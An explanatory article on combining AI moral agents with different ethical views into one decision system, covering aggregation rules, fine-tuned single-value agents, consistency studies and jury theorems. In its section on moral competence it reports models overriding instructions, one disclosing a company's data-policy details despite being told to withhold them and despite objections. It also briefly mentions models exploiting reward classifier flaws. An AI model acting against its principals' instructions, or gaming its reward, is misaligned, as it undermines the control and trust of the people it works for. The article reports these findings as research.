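# Combining Moral Agents with Different Normative Perspectives into One Decision System

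## What it means to combine moral agents into one decision system

Some artificial intelligence (AI) systems reach a moral judgment by having several moral agents judge the available options separately, then combining their judgments into one choice or answer. A moral agent here is a program, or part of a model, that scores options or writes answers from one moral view. The term does not imply that the program is conscious or can bear blame. An agent's moral view is its normative perspective, which may be an ethical theory, a single value such as loyalty, or the norms of a family or a company. The procedure that combines the judgments is an aggregation rule, and a set of models whose outputs it combines is an ensemble.

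People disagree about morality, but a machine that acts among them has to choose one action. *Norms, Values, and other Ethical Constructs* (2026) points out, in a discussion of agents that receive conflicting norms from several sources, that inaction is also a decision. Rautenbach and Keet (2020), in *Toward equipping Artificial Moral Agents with multiple ethical theories*, work through a version of the trolley problem. A train with failed brakes is heading for five people, and an automatic track system can divert it onto a line where it will kill one worker. Utilitarianism favours diverting the train because fewer people die. Egoism does too, because the system reasons on behalf of the train company, and one death brings the company less bad publicity and lower costs than five. Kantian ethics opposes it because it forbids using the worker as a mere means, and the commandment against killing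 also rules it out. Rautenbach and Keet object that a machine with one built-in theory ends up opposing everyone who holds a different one.

Moral disagreement is also harder to handle than other kinds. Robinson's *Moral disagreement and artificial intelligence* (2023) compares three cases. If Alice thinks the cinema is open and Bob thinks it is closed, a system can treat their opinions as evidence about which is true. If Carla wants to ski and Dan wants to snorkel, the system should look for a fair compromise. Emma and Fred both want a holiday, but only if it is morally permissible to take one instead of giving the money to charity, and they disagree about whether it is. Here a system could apply a moral theory regardless of their opinions, look for a compromise, or treat each opinion as evidence of the moral truth. Robinson finds proposals of all three sorts in the literature and little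 argument for choosing one over another.

### The moral vocabulary

Utilitarians judge an act by its consequences. In the classic version, pleasure is the only basic good and pain the only basic evil, and an act is right if and only if it produces a greater balance of good over bad, summed over everyone, than any alternative open to the person acting. The slogan "the greatest happiness for the greatest number" is slightly wrong because an act can make most people a little happier and still be wrong if a few people lose a great deal, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* explains.

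Deontologists hold that duties or rules constrain what a person may do. On the most familiar versions, some choices are forbidden however good their effects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007) uses the standard example of a surgeon with five patients dying of organ failure and one healthy patient whose organs would save them. If nothing else is at stake, simple consequentialism requires the surgeon to kill the healthy patient. These versions of deontology forbid it, even if the killing would prevent several other killings.

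Virtue ethicists start from character. A virtue such as honesty is a deep-seated disposition to notice, feel, choose and act in certain ways for the right reasons. Practical wisdom is the understanding that lets a good person see which features of a situation matter. Utilitarians, deontologists and virtue ethicists would usually all tell a bystander to help someone in need. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Virtue Ethics* (2003), the utilitarian points to the resulting well-being, the deontologist to a rule such as "do unto others as you would be done by", and the virtue ethicist to the fact that helping is charitable. So two agents can agree on a verdict and still differ in what they count as morally important. The same entry calls it reckless to credit someone with a virtue based on a single act, which suggests that a "virtue agent" that only scores options one at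 a time captures rather little of virtue ethics.

The moral foundations come from psychology, where Jonathan Haidt and Craig Joseph proposed them in 2004 to explain why moral concerns vary in patterned ways between people and cultures. Dognin, Rios and colleagues (2024), in *Contextual Moral Value Alignment Through Context-Based Aggregation*, list the usual five with their opposites: care and harm, fairness and cheating, loyalty and betrayal, authority and subversion, and sanctity and degradation. Four studies in *Liberals and conservatives rely on different sets of moral foundations* (2009) found that liberals endorsed and used care and fairness more than the other three, while conservatives drew on all five more evenly. Liberty has long been a candidate for a sixth foundation, and in 2023 proponents of the theory split fairness into equality and proportionality. Wu, Bouneffouf and Hsu (2026),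 in *Contextual Value Alignment via Multilayer Combinatorial Fusion*, keep the original five because psychologists have tested that list most widely.

Moral foundations theory describes what people care about but does not establish what is right. An agent built around sanctity therefore has a concern to focus on, but no guidance on what to do when sanctity conflicts with care. The aggregation rule has to settle that conflict.

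Many recent moral agents are fine-tuned large language models. A large language model is a program that has learned, from a very large body of text, to continue a passage piece by piece. Fine-tuning changes how the model answers by training it further, either on a smaller set of chosen examples or against a score that rewards some answers over others. Dognin and colleagues made five agents from one chat model with 12 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) by fine-tuning it five separate times, each time rewarding answers that fitted one foundation.

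### Theories, values and people

It matters a good deal what the agents stand for, although the arithmetic can look the same in every case.

In *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, Ecoffet and Lehman (2020) combine several ethical theories in a system that must act without knowing which one is correct. Each theory has a credence, which is the system's degree of belief in it. Credences range from 0 to 1 and add up to 1. They stay fixed, and might come from the designer's own beliefs or from a survey of the people concerned. An option's choiceworthiness is how good it is according to one theory.

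Dognin and colleagues combine single values. A value such as fairness can count without anyone believing it is the whole of morality. The weights form a "moral profile" of the user, with one number per value for how strongly the user adheres to it. In one of their examples, a company is deciding whether to automate a factory. Efficiency conflicts with the well-being of employees, and the same management may sincerely hold both values.

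People's views are a third possible input. Liao, Slavkovik and van der Torre (2018), in *Building Jiminy Cricket*, imagine a smart home that detects a teenager smoking marijuana where the drug is illegal. The house can do nothing, alert the adults, or alert both the adults and the police. The parents believe they should be told about bad behaviour and that, once they know, the police should not be involved. The manufacturer does not want to report customers unless the law requires it. Under the law, the house should alert the police. Each party has an "avatar" in the system, and the avatars together form what Liao and colleagues call a moral council.

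A weight of 0.35 means something different in each of these designs. A theory's weight is the degree of belief that the theory is right, while a value's weight is how much that consideration counts. A person's weight is their share of influence, and they can reasonably ask why it is not larger. Deciding what the weights represent is again Robinson's choice between evidence and compromise, but the numbers alone don't show which was chosen.

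*Normative Moral Pluralism for AI* (2025) holds that conflicting moral positions can each be acceptable in the same case, within a threshold that excludes unreasonable options. It therefore deliberately uses credences to represent how much each consideration should contribute. In *Accounting for Context*, Szabo and Modgil (2026) argue that the way theories are combined should also depend on the situation. For example, consequentialist reasoning assumes that an agent can tell what its actions will bring about, which is often false, and they think such facts should affect how the evaluations combine.

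### Kinds and stages of aggregation

*Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment* (Baum and Slavkovik, 2025) defines three kinds of aggregation function, which take different inputs.

*Value aggregation* takes the list of moral values that bear on one option and returns a single overall value. Baum and Slavkovik impose four conditions. The aggregate of a single value is that value. Adding a morally neutral value doesn't change the result, and adding a positive one raises it. If two lists differ in only one entry, the list with the higher entry cannot have a lower result. A plain sum meets all four conditions, but a plain average does not, because adding a neutral value lowers a positive average. The definition covers both adding up the same good across several people and the more awkward task of trading different goods against each other, such as dignity against historical truth.

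In *choice aggregation*, each participant ranks the options, perhaps incompletely, and the function returns one or more winners. There is no agreed list of conditions that the function should satisfy. One that Baum and Slavkovik find easy to defend is unanimity, which requires that if everybody ranks the same option first, that option alone wins.

*Uncertainty aggregation* deals with doubt, both about the facts and about which moral outlook to use. For an option a, it takes every pairing of a possible situation c with an outlook v, multiplies the value of the option under that pairing by the pairing's probability, and adds up the results:

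u(a) = Σ Pr(c, v) × v(a, c)

Taking a credence-weighted average of ethical theories counts as combining moral agents into one decision system. The average only makes sense if the theories' values are in units that can be added together.

Baum and Slavkovik also divide a machine's moral reasoning into stages, and illustrate them with a content-moderation program that must decide whether to censor a post containing "Napalm Girl", the war photograph of a naked child. In *moral evaluation*, the program picks out the facts that matter and judges the options by them. It ignores the hour of posting but considers that the picture shows a naked child, is in the public domain and is a historical document. Censoring gets a favourable mark on the first point, a neutral one on the second and an unfavourable one on the third. Leaving the post up gets one unfavourable mark and two favourable ones. Counting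 only favourable marks, censoring scores 1 and leaving the post up scores 2.

*Moral assessment* then sorts the options into permissible and impermissible. If an option needs two favourable marks, only leaving the post up is permissible. If a single unfavourable mark is a veto, neither option is. The marks are the same in both cases, so the result depends on the threshold someone chose, which is why Baum and Slavkovik regard aggregation as a moral choice in its own right. *Moral decision* means selecting and executing one of the permissible options. If there are none, the program needs a fallback, such as taking the least objectionable option, asking a human or deferring action.

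A stage can involve more than one kind of aggregation, and the same kind can occur at more than one stage. Scoring an option is the standard example of value aggregation, but evaluation can also involve uncertainty aggregation when there is doubt about which facts matter. So can assessment, when there is doubt about the threshold. Choice aggregation fits best at the end, when several permissible options remain and the people involved want different ones.

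Baum and Slavkovik also distinguish *moral aggregation*, which combines considerations inside the system's own reasoning, from *social aggregation*, which combines the judgments of different people. An ensemble of moral agents does not fit neatly into either category. The agents resemble voters, and designers use voting rules to combine their judgments, but a "sanctity agent" does not represent actual people the way the parents' avatar in the smart home does.

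### The clinic case

The following case and its numbers are invented, and the calculations are simple enough to do by hand. A clinic's AI assistant learns that a patient has not told a partner about a contagious infection. The assistant can tell the partner (T), press the patient to tell by a deadline (P), or keep the confidence (K). The example leaves out legal requirements. Three agents score the options.

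| Agent | Weight | T: tell the partner | P: press the patient | K: keep the confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 0.40 | 100 | 60 | 0 |
| Duty | 0.35 | 0 | 6 | 10 |
| Care | 0.25 | 0 | 10 | 4 |

The outcome agent scores the options by harm to the partner. A warning prevents that harm, while pressure on the patient may work too late. The duty agent gives the most weight to the promise of confidentiality. The care agent gives its top score to the option that protects the partner without betraying a frightened patient. Each agent ranks a different option first. The agents also differ in kind, as they tend to in real systems. Two resemble ethical theories, and the third is closer to a single value.

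The outcome agent scores options from 0 to 100, while the other two use 0 to 10. The outcome agent's gap between T and P is 40 points, four times the duty agent's full range, but the larger numbers need not express a stronger moral claim. Ecoffet and Lehman note that multiplying all of a theory's scores by a positive number, or adding a constant to them, leaves the preferences they represent unchanged. Scores of 100, 60 and 0 therefore express the same preferences as 10, 6 and 0, but a rule that adds up raw scores gives the first set ten times the weight. Dividing the outcome scores by ten would put all three agents on the same range, but it assumes that the distance from best to worst matters equally to each of them. A utilitarian who thinks the partner's health far outweighs a broken confidence would reject that assumption. Ecoffet and Lehman suspect that theories as different as utilitarianism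 and deontology may have no common scale.

The zeros are also ambiguous. The duty agent's 0 for T could mean that telling the partner is the worst of three tolerable options, or that it is forbidden. A strict deontologist would mean that it is forbidden, in which case no number of points from the other agents should make T acceptable. In Baum and Slavkovik's terms, a prohibition belongs to assessment, and the table contains only evaluation. What the assistant should do depends on how a rule treats the scales and the zeros, which the table does not specify.

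### From votes to fused answers

Early programs for moral reasoning tended to implement one moral theory. Rautenbach and Keet describe Jeremy, a utilitarian program. The user entered the available actions, how much pleasure each would bring to each person and how likely that pleasure was, and the program returned the action with the greatest net pleasure.

Work on combining moral agents began around 2018 with two approaches. In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017), which appeared at a conference the following year, Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues learned a model of moral preferences from 1.3 million visitors to the Moral Machine, a website about dilemmas for driverless cars. For a new dilemma, their system aggregates the learned preferences using a voting rule. Liao and colleagues had their council exchange arguments instead, because they did not want a majority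 poll to settle what is moral.

Since about 2000, philosophers had been working on how a person should act when unsure which moral theory is true. In a paper posted in 2020 and presented in 2021, Ecoffet and Lehman applied that work to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and reward. This was complicated because philosophers had mostly discussed a single choice between whole outcomes, whereas a learning program takes many small steps, each of which affects the dilemmas it faces later. Ecoffet and Lehman tested their methods in small grid worlds built around trolley problems.

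Since 2024 the agents have increasingly been language models. Dognin and colleagues trained another model to write one reply from the five agents' replies and the user's moral profile. In March 2026, Wu, Bouneffouf and Hsu split the replies into single moral claims before combining them, because whole replies can contradict one another (*Enhancing Value Alignment of LLMs with Multi-agent system and Combinatorial Fusion*). Their August 2026 system repeats the combining step over several layers. Because these agents write free text, the system has no short list like T, P and K to vote on and must first identify the candidate decisions.

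## How a moral perspective is built into an agent

The duty agent in the clinic example was a row of three numbers. To build a real one, a designer has to decide its inputs, its outputs, and where its view of duty comes from. The four common methods are a scoring function, a language model fine-tuned on one value, a language model with a role in its prompt, and a set of written norms for each stakeholder.

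### Four ways to build an agent

A choiceworthiness function takes a description of each option and returns a number. The description must already contain the morally relevant facts, such as the expected pleasures that users entered into the utilitarian program Jeremy. Duties can also be represented as numbers. Rautenbach and Keet describe a successor to Jeremy that gives each duty an integer for how strongly it bears on an action, then checks whether the sum is positive. Such a function is easy to inspect, and the same inputs always produce the same output. But someone has to make most of the moral judgments before it runs, such as deciding that breaking a confidence counts as −3 rather than −30. It is also a poor fit for strict deontology, because once duties have weights, enough good on the other side can outweigh any of them.

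A fine-tuned language model takes a question in ordinary language and returns a written answer, so nobody has to turn the facts into numbers. The designer chooses the training examples or the reward, but has much less control over what the model learns from them.

A prompted model has the same input and output, but its moral perspective comes from an instruction, without additional training. One prompt in *Where Paths Split* (2026) gives deontology and utilitarianism a percentage weight each and tells the model to settle close cases in favour of the heavier one. *Using Large Language Models to Construct Virtual Top Managers* (2026) describes a persona to the model partly through scores from 0 to 10 on the moral foundations. Prompts are easy to write and change. However, a model prompted with "deontology 70%" may not actually apply that weight, and tendencies from its earlier training may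 override the assigned perspective.

An agent that represents a stakeholder can hold explicit norms, like the avatars of the parents and the manufacturer in the smart home. Given the facts of a situation, it returns the norms that apply, which the system then has to reconcile with those of the other stakeholders. People can inspect the agent's reasoning, but somebody has to write the norms down. Rautenbach and Keet object that norms written for one situation don't cover the next, and that a full record of one stakeholder's values could take gigabytes. They would instead store the stakeholder's ethical theory, which takes a few kilobytes. Their entry for utilitarianism records that actions are judged by their consequences, that only humans count morally, and that the principle is to satisfy everyone's preferences.

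### Training an agent on one value

To score how well an answer fits a value, Dognin and colleagues trained one classifier per moral foundation on Social Chemistry, a dataset in which people judged everyday actions. They labeled negative judgments 0 and neutral or positive judgments 1. Given a new piece of text, the loyalty classifier returns the probability that the text's label for loyalty is 1.

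That probability served as the reward. The chat model answered training questions, the classifier scored the answers, and proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement-learning method, adjusted the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Designers can add a penalty for differing too much from the original model, which makes it harder for the model to earn rewards with text that exploits flaws in the classifier. Dognin and colleagues tested the five resulting agents on 5,000 new questions.

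| Value | Conformity before training | Conformity after training | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loyalty | 74.38% | 98.20% | 23.82 |
| Care | 74.70% | 96.74% | 22.04 |
| Sanctity | 78.37% | 93.05% | 14.68 |
| Authority | 91.58% | 98.83% | 7.25 |
| Fairness | 85.20% | 92.40% | 7.20 |

The classifiers that supplied the reward also produced these percentages. The table therefore shows that training raised the scores it was meant to raise, but not that the loyalty classifier measures loyalty. It may not, because neutral judgments counted as good, so an answer with nothing disloyal in it might score as well as one that gives loyalty as its reason. This may be part of why the untrained model already scored between 74% and 92%.

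The table also gives each agent's score only on its own value. If the care agent had risen just as far on loyalty, the care and loyalty agents might be near-duplicates. *MoralReason* (2025) used reinforcement learning to train each model on one ethical theory, then tested it on unfamiliar cases and scored it on the other theories too. Training on deontology raised the deontology score from 0.207 to 0.657 and cut the virtue ethics score from 0.586 to 0.079. Training on utilitarianism left deontology at 0.014 and virtue ethics at 0.022. Training on virtue ethics brought no improvement, probably because the base model already leaned toward virtue ethics.

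### The Moral Integrity Corpus

Wu and colleagues started from the same chat model but dropped the reward classifiers and used direct preference optimization (DPO) instead. DPO trains a model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected, and makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the other. They chose it because it is simpler and more stable than PPO and needs less data. They trained only a small set of added parameters, so one graphics processor was enough. They trained each agent for a single pass over the examples in the Moral Integrity Corpus labelled with its value.

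What these agents learn therefore depends on the labels. For *The Moral Integrity Corpus*, Ziems, Yu and colleagues (2022) took questions from the Reddit forum AskReddit, collected replies from three chatbots and kept the exchanges with moral content. For each exchange, three annotators each wrote a "rule of thumb" about right and wrong that applied to the reply, marked which moral foundations the rule involved, and revised the reply to fit the rule or be neutral. The corpus has about 38,000 exchanges, 99,000 distinct rules and 114,000 sets of annotations.

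In one exchange, a user asks whether the chatbot ever smokes marijuana illegally, and it replies that smoking helps its anxiety. One rule for this exchange is that breaking the law is wrong, which involves the authority foundation. Another is that people should be able to use any medical treatment that works, which involves both care and liberty. Annotators could mark several foundations or none, so one example can be in the training sets of several agents. Liberty is a sixth label in the corpus, but Wu and colleagues built no agent for it.

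A label identifies the concern a rule is about, but the rule may not favour that concern. "You don't have to stand by a friend who steals from you" (an invented example) could reasonably be labelled as loyalty. An agent trained on it would learn when loyalty isn't required, which might be worth learning but is different from learning to put loyalty first.

The labels are also noisy. On a scale where 100 means perfect agreement with the original labels, human annotators scored 57 for care and 31 for sanctity. All the annotators lived in the United States, and only a quarter leaned conservative. Those who leaned liberal showed the usual emphasis on care and fairness, so the authority, loyalty and sanctity agents learned largely from people who give those values less weight. Ziems and colleagues collected the rules to help explain the moral assumptions in chatbot replies, not to form a coherent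 ethical system.

Wu and colleagues report no test of whether each agent follows its value. Their fine-tuned models write the answers, but a separate classifier scores every moral claim on all five values. They treat the classifier's loyalty scores as the loyalty agent's judgments, even though the model trained on loyalty contributes sentences to the pool and does not score them.

### Talking about loyalty and reasoning from it

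An agent might tell a user to stand by a friend because it treats the friendship as decisive, or because such phrases were common in its training data. A single answer doesn't show which. If the agent reasons from loyalty, its advice should be able to change when the question is about a stranger instead, and should stay the same when only the wording changes. It should also apply loyalty to subjects that its training never covered.

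Some evidence suggests that views carry over. In *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas*, Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026) wrote four "constitutions" for a model with 7 billion parameters. Three were based on consequentialism, deontology and virtue ethics, and the fourth required the model to be subordinate to humans. A larger model rewrote answers to harmful requests to fit one of the constitutions. Del Pinal and colleagues then fine-tuned the small model on 500 of these answers and 500 ordinary helpful ones. In the narrow versions, all 500 rewritten answers concerned a single topic, either harassment or illegal acts.

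They then asked each model whether it would make various statements about ethics, such as that it has a duty to follow moral rules whatever the consequences. The models took on the expected views even after narrow training. For example, the one trained on consequentialist answers agreed significantly more with consequentialist statements than with deontological ones. The training did generalise, from refusing to help with harassment to endorsing a theory of ethics. But some constitutions carried over better than others, and agreeing with a statement doesn't show how a model would act.

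Another approach is to look inside the model. In *Probing Ethical Framework Representations in Large Language Models*, Xu, Rusnak and Kaplan (2026) trained simple classifiers, called probes, on the internal activity of six models for each of five ethical frameworks. They found that the models represented the frameworks partly separately. Probes for deontology worked to some extent on virtue scenarios, while probes for commonsense morality failed badly on justice scenarios. But the probes relied partly on surface features of the test questions, so they may have picked up how deontological examples are phrased as well as what deontology requires.

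A value such as care has a further problem, because it specifies much less than an ethical theory does. In the runaway train case, someone gets hurt whether or not the system diverts the train. Utilitarians and Kantians can both care about harm and still disagree about what to do, because their theories also specify whether the number of people hurt matters and whether one person may be used to save others. Care alone settles neither question. A care agent will still produce an answer, so the answer must depend on something else, most likely the base model's existing habits. All five agents share that base model, so in hard cases they may be less independent than their names suggest. It is therefore reasonable to call a single value a normative perspective only in the weak sense that it gives the agent something to look for.

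### Do models apply a stance consistently?

Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026), in *Incoherent by Design?*, tested whether language models contradict themselves within one school of moral thought. They wrote four scenarios, such as lying to a mother with dementia about her husband's death. For each scenario, they wrote three prompts in the spirit of each of three schools (deontology, utilitarianism and virtue ethics), 36 prompts in all. Three models with between 7 and 20 billion parameters answered every prompt. With help from AI agents, the researchers translated the answers into logical statements about what is obligatory or permissible. They then compared, pair by pair, each model's three answers for the same scenario and school.

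The deontological prompts about the mother with dementia had the highest contradiction rate, an average of 78% over the three models. The other rates were much lower, and often zero. Adding up the results for each scenario gives contradictions in 9 of 36 pairs for deontology, 7 of 36 for utilitarianism and 3 of 36 for virtue ethics.

These numbers are weaker evidence than they look. The prompts never named a theory or told the model to adopt one, and they differed in more than wording. In one deontological prompt, lying to the mother violates a duty to tell the truth, while in another, telling her the truth neglects a duty to protect her. A model that leans towards whichever duty the prompt mentions is suggestible, which is different from failing to hold a stance it was given. Some of the contradictions are also debatable. In one worked example, one answer makes the choice depend on motives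 and consequences while the other calls for weighing honesty against harm, and most people would see those as compatible.

van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, worked on a much larger scale and assigned no stance at all. They took 2,939 personal conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, and had another model rewrite them without changing the underlying conflict. Four models from 2024 and 2025 then judged who was at fault. Small edits, such as changing the weather, flipped 7.5% of verdicts, which is about as often as the models disagreed with themselves on repeated runs. Retelling the story from a different point of view flipped 24.3%.

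The way the question was asked also affected the verdicts. Moving the same instructions from the user's message to the system message, where developers usually put standing instructions, flipped 22.5% of verdicts on the original stories. Removing the instructions and the fixed answer categories flipped 55%, though part of that may be because free-form advice is hard to categorize. This is a concern for anyone who builds agents by prompt, because if the position of neutral instructions can change a verdict, the position of a moral role might too. Two agents could then disagree because their prompts are formatted differently.

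### Competence before content

In *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026) argue that a system has to be capable of a coherent policy before it makes sense to ask which values it is aligned with. A policy is coherent, on their account, if its verdicts stay the same when nothing morally relevant changes and respond when something does. Any moral target, whether utilitarian, deontological or pluralist, implies some mapping from situations to verdicts, and a system can follow that mapping only if its policy is coherent.

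They measure this competence with four scores. In one of their scenarios, an agent detects a chemical leak while under instructions to wait for legal review.

- Stability (S) is high if rewording the scenario doesn't change how often the agent intervenes.
- Monotonicity (M) is high if the intervention rate moves in one direction, or stays put, as the threatened harm grows.
- Decisiveness (D) is 1 minus four times the average of p(1 − p), where p is the intervention rate. It is 0 if the agent intervenes half the time and 0.64 if it intervenes 90% of the time.
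- Pareto viability (P) covers cases where everyone affected prefers the same option and every authority permits it. If the agent picks that option in a share c of trials, P = 2c − 1.

The overall score is C = (S × M × D × max(0, P))^(1/4), so a zero on any component makes the total zero.

Libert and colleagues ran nine models through three scenarios, each with five wordings and five levels of stakes, for 10,500 trials per model. No model met all four conditions in every scenario. Average scores ranged from 0.53 to 0.75, and doing well in one scenario did not predict doing well in another. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.99 on the chemical spill and 0.21 on a scenario about disclosing a financial company's data policy. Rewording alone changed a model's verdict rate by as much as 99 percentage points. Libert and colleagues conclude that agents based on language models are not currently the kind of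 thing to which alignment can meaningfully apply.

If that is right, fine-tuning on loyalty gives a model moral content that it can't reliably use. But three scenarios are too few to support that conclusion. The researchers designed the dilemmas so that both actions were defensible, and wording should matter most when the options are nearly tied. They also gave the models no moral view to apply. In the data-policy scenario, two of the best results came from models with firm but opposite preferences. Claude Sonnet 4.6 almost always disclosed the details, while Kimi K2.6 usually followed the instruction to withhold them. So giving an agent one clear moral view might make its choices somewhat more coherent, but it might also make the agent rigid. Claude kept disclosing even after the legal team reported errors in the documents and the customer asked to read the policy online instead.

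None of these three studies trains or instructs a model to hold one named view and then checks whether its verdicts stay the same when the wording changes. For agents in an ensemble, this is the most important experiment, and it would not be hard to run.

Designers of ensembles can reply that an agent may not need to understand loyalty or hold a coherent moral policy, because no single agent makes the decision. It may be enough for its signal to differ from the other agents' signals and stay the same from one run to the next. *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models* (Costa, Alves and Vicente, 2025) provides some support. In the study, 15 models played 100 characters and answered each item of a 30-item questionnaire on the moral foundations ten times, on a scale from 0 to 5. The same character's answers typically varied by about 0.01 points in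 the steadiest model and 0.3 in the least steady ones. Differences between characters were roughly 0.7 to 1 point, so even in the least steady models, changing the character had at least twice the effect of repeating the question.

That covers repeating identical questions with the models' randomness set low, but not rewording them, which van Nuenen and Sachdeva found to be the larger problem. Agents built from one base model may also react to a rewording in the same way, and then combining them would not cancel the error. The reply also doesn't address what the weights mean. A user who sets loyalty to 0.35 expects that number to control how much loyalty counts. If the signal is stable and distinct but tracks something else, such as a friendly tone, the system could still produce good answers, but the user would be adjusting the wrong thing.

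## The arguments for moral diversity inside a decision system

Five agents cost more to build than one, and each must be trained and kept consistent. The main arguments for using several anyway appeal to uncertainty about which moral theory is right, the cancelling of errors, better problem solving, legitimacy, and the value of diversity itself. Some of these arguments work only if moral questions have correct answers. Moral realists believe they do, because they hold that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks. Anti-realists deny this, so they need different arguments. Some of the arguments may also support having many different systems instead of one system with several agents.

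### Uncertainty about which theory is right

Kyle Bogosian argued in 2017 that, because moral philosophers disagree so widely, a machine that relies on one theory is unlikely to judge correctly. Takeshita, Rzepka and Araki (2023), in *Towards Theory-based Moral AI*, built a system on the strength of this argument. It has three premises:

1. Nobody knows which moral theory is correct.
2. A system that follows one theory will act wrongly wherever that theory is mistaken.
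3. A system that gives weight to several theories will make fewer mistakes, or less serious ones.

Therefore, designers should put several theories into the system.

Disagreement among philosophers supports the claim that nobody knows which moral theory is right. In the survey that Takeshita and colleagues cite, 32% favoured consequentialism, 31% deontology and 37% virtue ethics. Even if exactly one of the three is right, and each theory's share of support is its chance of being right, the most popular theory has only a 37% chance.

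*Normative Moral Pluralism for AI* argues that values such as liberty and loyalty really do conflict, so a decision would need several perspectives even if nobody were uncertain about anything. Its example is a robot caring for a man with severe cognitive impairment who physically resists essential treatment. Consequentialism favours sedating him, deontology counts against overriding his autonomy, and virtue ethics rules out harsh restraint. The robot gives minimal sedation, guides him gently and reassures him. But a thoughtful consequentialist could choose the same plan, since terror and humiliation are harms too. The example therefore supports only the weaker claim that a crude version of one theory misses relevant considerations.

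The other two premises are easier to test with numbers. As an invented example, suppose that one of three theories is correct, that each is equally likely to be correct, and that each mistaken theory still gives the right verdict in 80% of yes-or-no cases, because moral theories agree about most everyday matters. A system that picks one theory at random and sticks to it will be right in (100 + 80 + 80) / 3 = 86.7% of cases, on average. If the system takes a majority vote instead, the correct theory always votes the right way, so the vote is wrong only when both mistaken theories are wrong. If their errors are independent, that happens in 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of cases, and the system is right 96% of the time. If they always err in the same cases, the system is right only 80% of the time, which is worse than picking a theory at random.

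A common objection is that adding a mistaken theory makes decisions worse than following the correct theory alone. This is true, but nobody knows which theory is correct, so the useful comparison is with guessing which one to follow. Whether voting does better than guessing depends on how often the mistaken theories fail in the same cases. In this example, voting does better as long as the second mistaken theory fails in fewer than two thirds of the cases where the first one does.

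Harman (2015), in *The Irrelevance of Moral Uncertainty*, makes a different objection to the argument. Suppose someone believes that they are morally required to do something fairly unimportant, but thinks there is a small chance that it is deeply wrong. Harman argues that if the act is in fact required, they should do it rather than play it safe. Otherwise, she says, people who believed a false moral view would be blameless when they acted on it.

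Even if that is right about people, it doesn't help a designer much. Nobody can program a machine to do what morality requires without first deciding what that is, and the question arises because the designer is uncertain. Nor is anyone trying to excuse the machine. The argument from uncertainty therefore seems sound as a case for hedging, but it doesn't establish that credences alone should set the weights. For example, Szabo and Modgil's hypothetical firefighting robot may have reason to rely less on consequentialism in an emergency, however much support the theory has in general, because consequentialist reasoning works poorly when time and computing power are short.

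### Cancelling errors

Crowds can be more accurate than their members, and the same might be true of moral agents:

1. The moral questions that the system faces have correct answers.
2. Each agent is right more often than it is wrong.
3. The agents do not all make the same mistakes.

Therefore, their combined judgment will be more accurate than the typical agent's.

The classic support is a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. In the version presented in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems*, the members of a group vote on a question with two possible answers, one of which is correct. Each voter has the same chance p of being right, p is above one half, and voters are right or wrong independently of one another. Under these conditions, the majority's chance of being right increases as the group grows and approaches 1.

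For five judges with p = 0.6, the majority is right if three, four or five of them are. There are ten ways to choose which three judges are right and five ways to choose which four, so the probability is

10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ = 0.346 + 0.259 + 0.078 = 0.683

A majority vote among five independent judges is right 68% of the time if each judge is right 60% of the time, but only 32% of the time if each is right 40% of the time. In the second case, the panel is worse than any of its members. Voting amplifies whatever tendency the judges have, and without an answer key nobody can tell whether the moral agents on a panel are right 60% or 40% of the time.

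A majority vote can also be less accurate than its best judge when the judges differ in competence. If one judge is right 80% of the time and two others 60%, a majority of the three is right only 74.4% of the time. Dietrich and Spiekermann report in *Jury Theorems* that the most accurate rule weights each independent voter by competence, and gives a negative weight to anyone who is wrong more often than right. The ideal weight is proportional to log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the voter's probability of being right. The 80% judge gets 1.39 and the others 0.41 each, so the two weaker judges can never outvote the stronger one. This rule would handle mistaken moral theories very well, but no one can measure how often a moral theory is right.

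#### The ambiguity decomposition

Many moral agents return scores instead of votes. For these, the relevant result is the ambiguity decomposition, which Krogh and Vedelsby, in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, derived for groups of neural networks. If the ensemble's output is a weighted average of its members' outputs, with positive weights that add up to 1, then

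ensemble error = average member error − spread

When an ensemble averages its members' outputs, its error equals the members' average error minus their spread. Error is the squared distance from the correct answer, and spread is the members' average squared distance from the ensemble's output. Because spread is never negative, the ensemble's error can't exceed the members' average error. The formula is an algebraic identity, so it holds whether or not the members' errors are independent.

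In the table, five agents with equal weights score an option from 0 to 10. The scores are invented.

| Agents' scores | Correct score | Average member error | Spread | Ensemble error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 4, 5, 6, 8 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 0, 4, 5, 6, 10 | 6 | 11.4 | 10.4 | 1 |
| 2, 4, 5, 6, 8 | 10 | 29 | 4 | 25 |

In the top row, averaging removes most of the individual error. In the middle row, the two most extreme agents are further apart. The spread more than doubles, but so does the average error, and the result is no better. Making agents more extreme therefore does not in itself make an ensemble more accurate. In the bottom row, the agents give the same scores as in the top row, but all of them are too low. The spread is still 4, but it hardly helps because averaging can't remove an error that all the agents share.

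Krogh and Vedelsby point out that the spread can be estimated from questions whose correct answers are unknown, but the members' errors can't. This was an advantage for their networks, since unlabelled data is easy to get and they could get correct answers for a test set. However precisely a designer of moral agents measures disagreement, the measurement would not distinguish the top row of the table from the bottom one.

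#### Shared errors

Voters who never communicate can still make the same mistakes, because they may have seen the same misleading evidence or learned the same concepts. Dietrich and Spiekermann give the example of an innocent defendant who looks exactly like the murderer in a security video. Most jurors will get that case wrong, and a larger jury is more likely to reach the wrong verdict. If jurors are competent in more cases than not, larger juries still do better overall, but their accuracy levels off below 100%. In the clinic example, if the patient's record wrongly lists an infection as contagious, the outcome, duty and care agents will all base their judgments on that error.

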